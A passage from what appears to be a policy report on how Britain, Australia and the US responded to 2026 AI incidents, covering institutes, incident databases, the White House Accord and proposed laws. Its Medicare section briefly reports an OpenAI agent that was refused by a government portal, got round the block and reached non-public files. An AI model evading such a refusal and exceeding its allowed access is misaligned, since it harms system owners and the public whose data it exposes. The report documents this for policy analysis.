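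The evaluation also attracted attention abroad. Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also promised that guidance on evaluations would come in July, but this is weaker evidence of the evaluation's influence, because the institutes' international network had planned the guidance before anyone tested Mythos.

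Anthropic's findings, rather than the British test, prompted some of the international reaction. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, the company agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, on weaknesses that Mythos had identified, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). In Washington, President Trump's June order on testing models before release appears to have been a reaction to the cyber risks of frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That does not show that the British test prompted the order.

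Within six weeks of Anthropic's announcement, British ministers and regulators had used existing powers to warn businesses, essential services and banks. The effect on legislation is much harder to find. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already going through Parliament before the test. In October the government extended two pilots that had helped fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems, but was still only "examining" stronger legal protections, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency.

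### From the AI Incident Database to a standard

The AI Incident Database's influence on standards is less certain. McGregor credits the OECD's 2025 reporting framework with starting the standards work at ETSI and ISO, and says the OECD built it "on foundations that we helped lay".

The dates fit McGregor's account, since the database opened in 2020, five years before the framework. He also had a way to pass on what the database's editors had learned, because he belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts and has written for the organisation on incident reporting with Kathrin Grosse. But he is describing the success of his own project, and the order of events doesn't show how much the database influenced the framework.

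The OECD departed from the database on the most basic question, what counts as an incident, by leaving out near harm. The database may therefore have contributed practical experience and examples more than definitions. Working papers showing the source of each of the framework's 29 criteria would be much better evidence of its contribution than McGregor's account or a resemblance between two forms.

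The European Commission named the framework as the model for its draft form for serious incidents. The framework's influence on ETSI and ISO is harder to confirm, because the evidence is McGregor's account.

A standard could also disappoint the people who inspired it. McGregor and Grosse found that security specialists and people working on other kinds of safety need different things from an incident report, and that forcing one group's methods on the other slows adoption. For instance, a form designed for attacks on AI systems would be poorly suited to reporting the mistranslated greeting.

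### The Medicare breach and Australia's new rules

Australia allows a better before-and-after comparison because its ministers had explained their position shortly before the incident became known. They had also heard the case for change. In August 2025, a study drawing on 64 experts reported that the vast majority found current laws inadequate against all five AI threats they considered, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The study's lead author said no regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose AI.

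The Australian Government was not persuaded, and in April 2026 its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026) kept existing laws as the foundation for handling AI risks. In May, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said Australia had no single AI regulator because AI would be part of the whole economy, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

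In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law on national AI standards. SBS reported that it would cover areas such as data centres' energy and water use, education and workplace rights. But Charlton still wanted every relevant agency to share responsibility for AI safety, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), from the website of Kate Chaney, an independent MP who disagreed with him.

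By then the breach had already happened, though nobody in the government knew. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and later reports give the sequence:

- 18 June: An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines asks a Medicare statistics portal for data. The portal refuses, and the agent finds a way round the block. It reaches non-public files, but OpenAI later finds no evidence that it saw patient records.
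- August: OpenAI discovers the breach during a review that it began after the attack on Hugging Face.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public mailbox that researchers use to report possible vulnerabilities.
- 15 September: Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, tells the national cyber security centre.
- Late September: Albanese makes the breach public and sets up a taskforce.
- 10 November: The government accepts all 18 of the resulting review's recommendations and announces a regulator.

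The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had gone to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). OpenAI already knew about the breach, but the government did not learn of it until the email.

The review recommended that the government consider requiring reports, within set deadlines, when AI systems misbehave or agents cause cyber incidents. It also suggested considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Under the government's plan, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly and open their models to independent evaluation. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep up with rule changes, according to Piper Alderman's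 *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Compulsory reporting is well suited to this incident, but it would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. It discovered the breach some time in August, so at most 40 of those days came after the discovery. A deadline that started at discovery would not have shortened the time before it, which was at least 44 days.

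Sources disagree about who would test the models. Information Age reports that officials said Australia's AI Safety Institute would do it, while LBC reports in *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* that the regulator would. Piper Alderman describes the regulator as the enforcer and the institute as its source of technical expertise. This arrangement would keep testing separate from punishment, much as a Commons committee has proposed for Britain.

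Albanese had announced the legislation in July, before the incident, but the incident probably changed what the government wanted in it. Within four months ministers went from rejecting a single AI regulator to promising one, and the duty to report addresses their complaint about OpenAI. Other events also pushed the government in this direction, including the Hugging Face attack and, by Albanese's account, a loss of public support for AI companies. Even OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary.

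The government learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to disclose it. No institute's test or incident database had uncovered it. Outsiders can't compare the 18 recommendations with the evidence behind them because the government has not released the full review. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The police have not opened a criminal investigation, saying that nobody formally reported a crime.

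A parliamentary committee has since made more detailed proposals. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), published on 2 December, summarises its 46 recommendations. The committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of institutes. This matters because Australia is still trying to persuade frontier developers to train models there. The committee would also bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to report, but they could still conduct their own investigations.

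All this would require many more testers. The committee recommends more money for the institute. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the qualified people will come from.

### The White House Accord

The American government responded to the same summer of incidents with much less public testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring set out its four layers:

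- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems by accident.
- An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls and monitoring work properly.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

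None of the layers includes testing by the government. Trump called the approach "self-policing", and the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023.

The incidents seem to have had some influence on the Accord, since its first layer mentions models that hack or get into systems by accident, as several had that summer. The influence of the US centre's evaluations is harder to see. An audit also differs from an evaluation, because an auditor may confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without finding out whether its newest model could take over a hospital's network.

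Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise competition concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement between companies to slow AI development.

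### What Congress might ask of government evaluators

Members of Congress have proposed giving government testers a much larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What it would add |
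|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

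Schiff's bill would require the government to approve or block a model's release based on test results. British and American testers have so far avoided making such decisions, with good reason, because a model may fail a test of an ability and still have it. Officials would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and a company whose model they blocked would have a strong incentive to challenge their methods.

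Both the SAFE AI Act and the Australian committee's proposal would make it easier for evaluators to examine models that companies use internally for months before release. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a centre with a regular budget of $10 million a year could not place staff in several companies' offices without much more money. None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December.

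### Do institutes delay binding rules?

Some critics suspect that institutes and databases make AI look supervised, which makes it easier for governments to delay binding rules. Britain is the obvious example. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* criticised the government for still not introducing a bill, although Britain had the world's first institute.

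Ministers tend to mention Britain's institute when asked about AI risks, as one did in the House of Lords in June 2026, according to Hansard. In September, after reports that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported the Cabinet Office's reply that Britain had the best-funded institute in the world and would base its policy on evidence. Charlton pointed to Australia's new institute while arguing against a single regulator. Parliament could not always question the British testers. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

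Britain might not have legislated sooner without an institute. The LabourList article itself blames competing priorities and proposes making the institute the regulator. The United States has a much smaller institute and no federal law on frontier models either, while the EU proposed its AI Act two years before any institute existed. The accusation of delaying legislation fits databases even less well, since McGregor has spent years asking governments to collect incident reports themselves.

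Governments reply that they need evidence before they can write good rules. *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says research on AI safety will "inform when and how to respond". This argument is reasonable when rules depend on what models can do, such as a rule that a company must delay releasing a model above a certain level of hacking ability. If officials set that level without good tests, they could hold back harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

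Limited evidence is a poor reason to delay a duty to report incidents or to give testers access, because governments would get much of their evidence that way. Australia could see without a better evaluation that nobody should learn of a breach through a public mailbox 84 days later. But it needs technical advice on questions its planned bill leaves open, including whether to define a frontier AI company by computing power, capability or revenue. The government plans to announce more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the bill in 2027.
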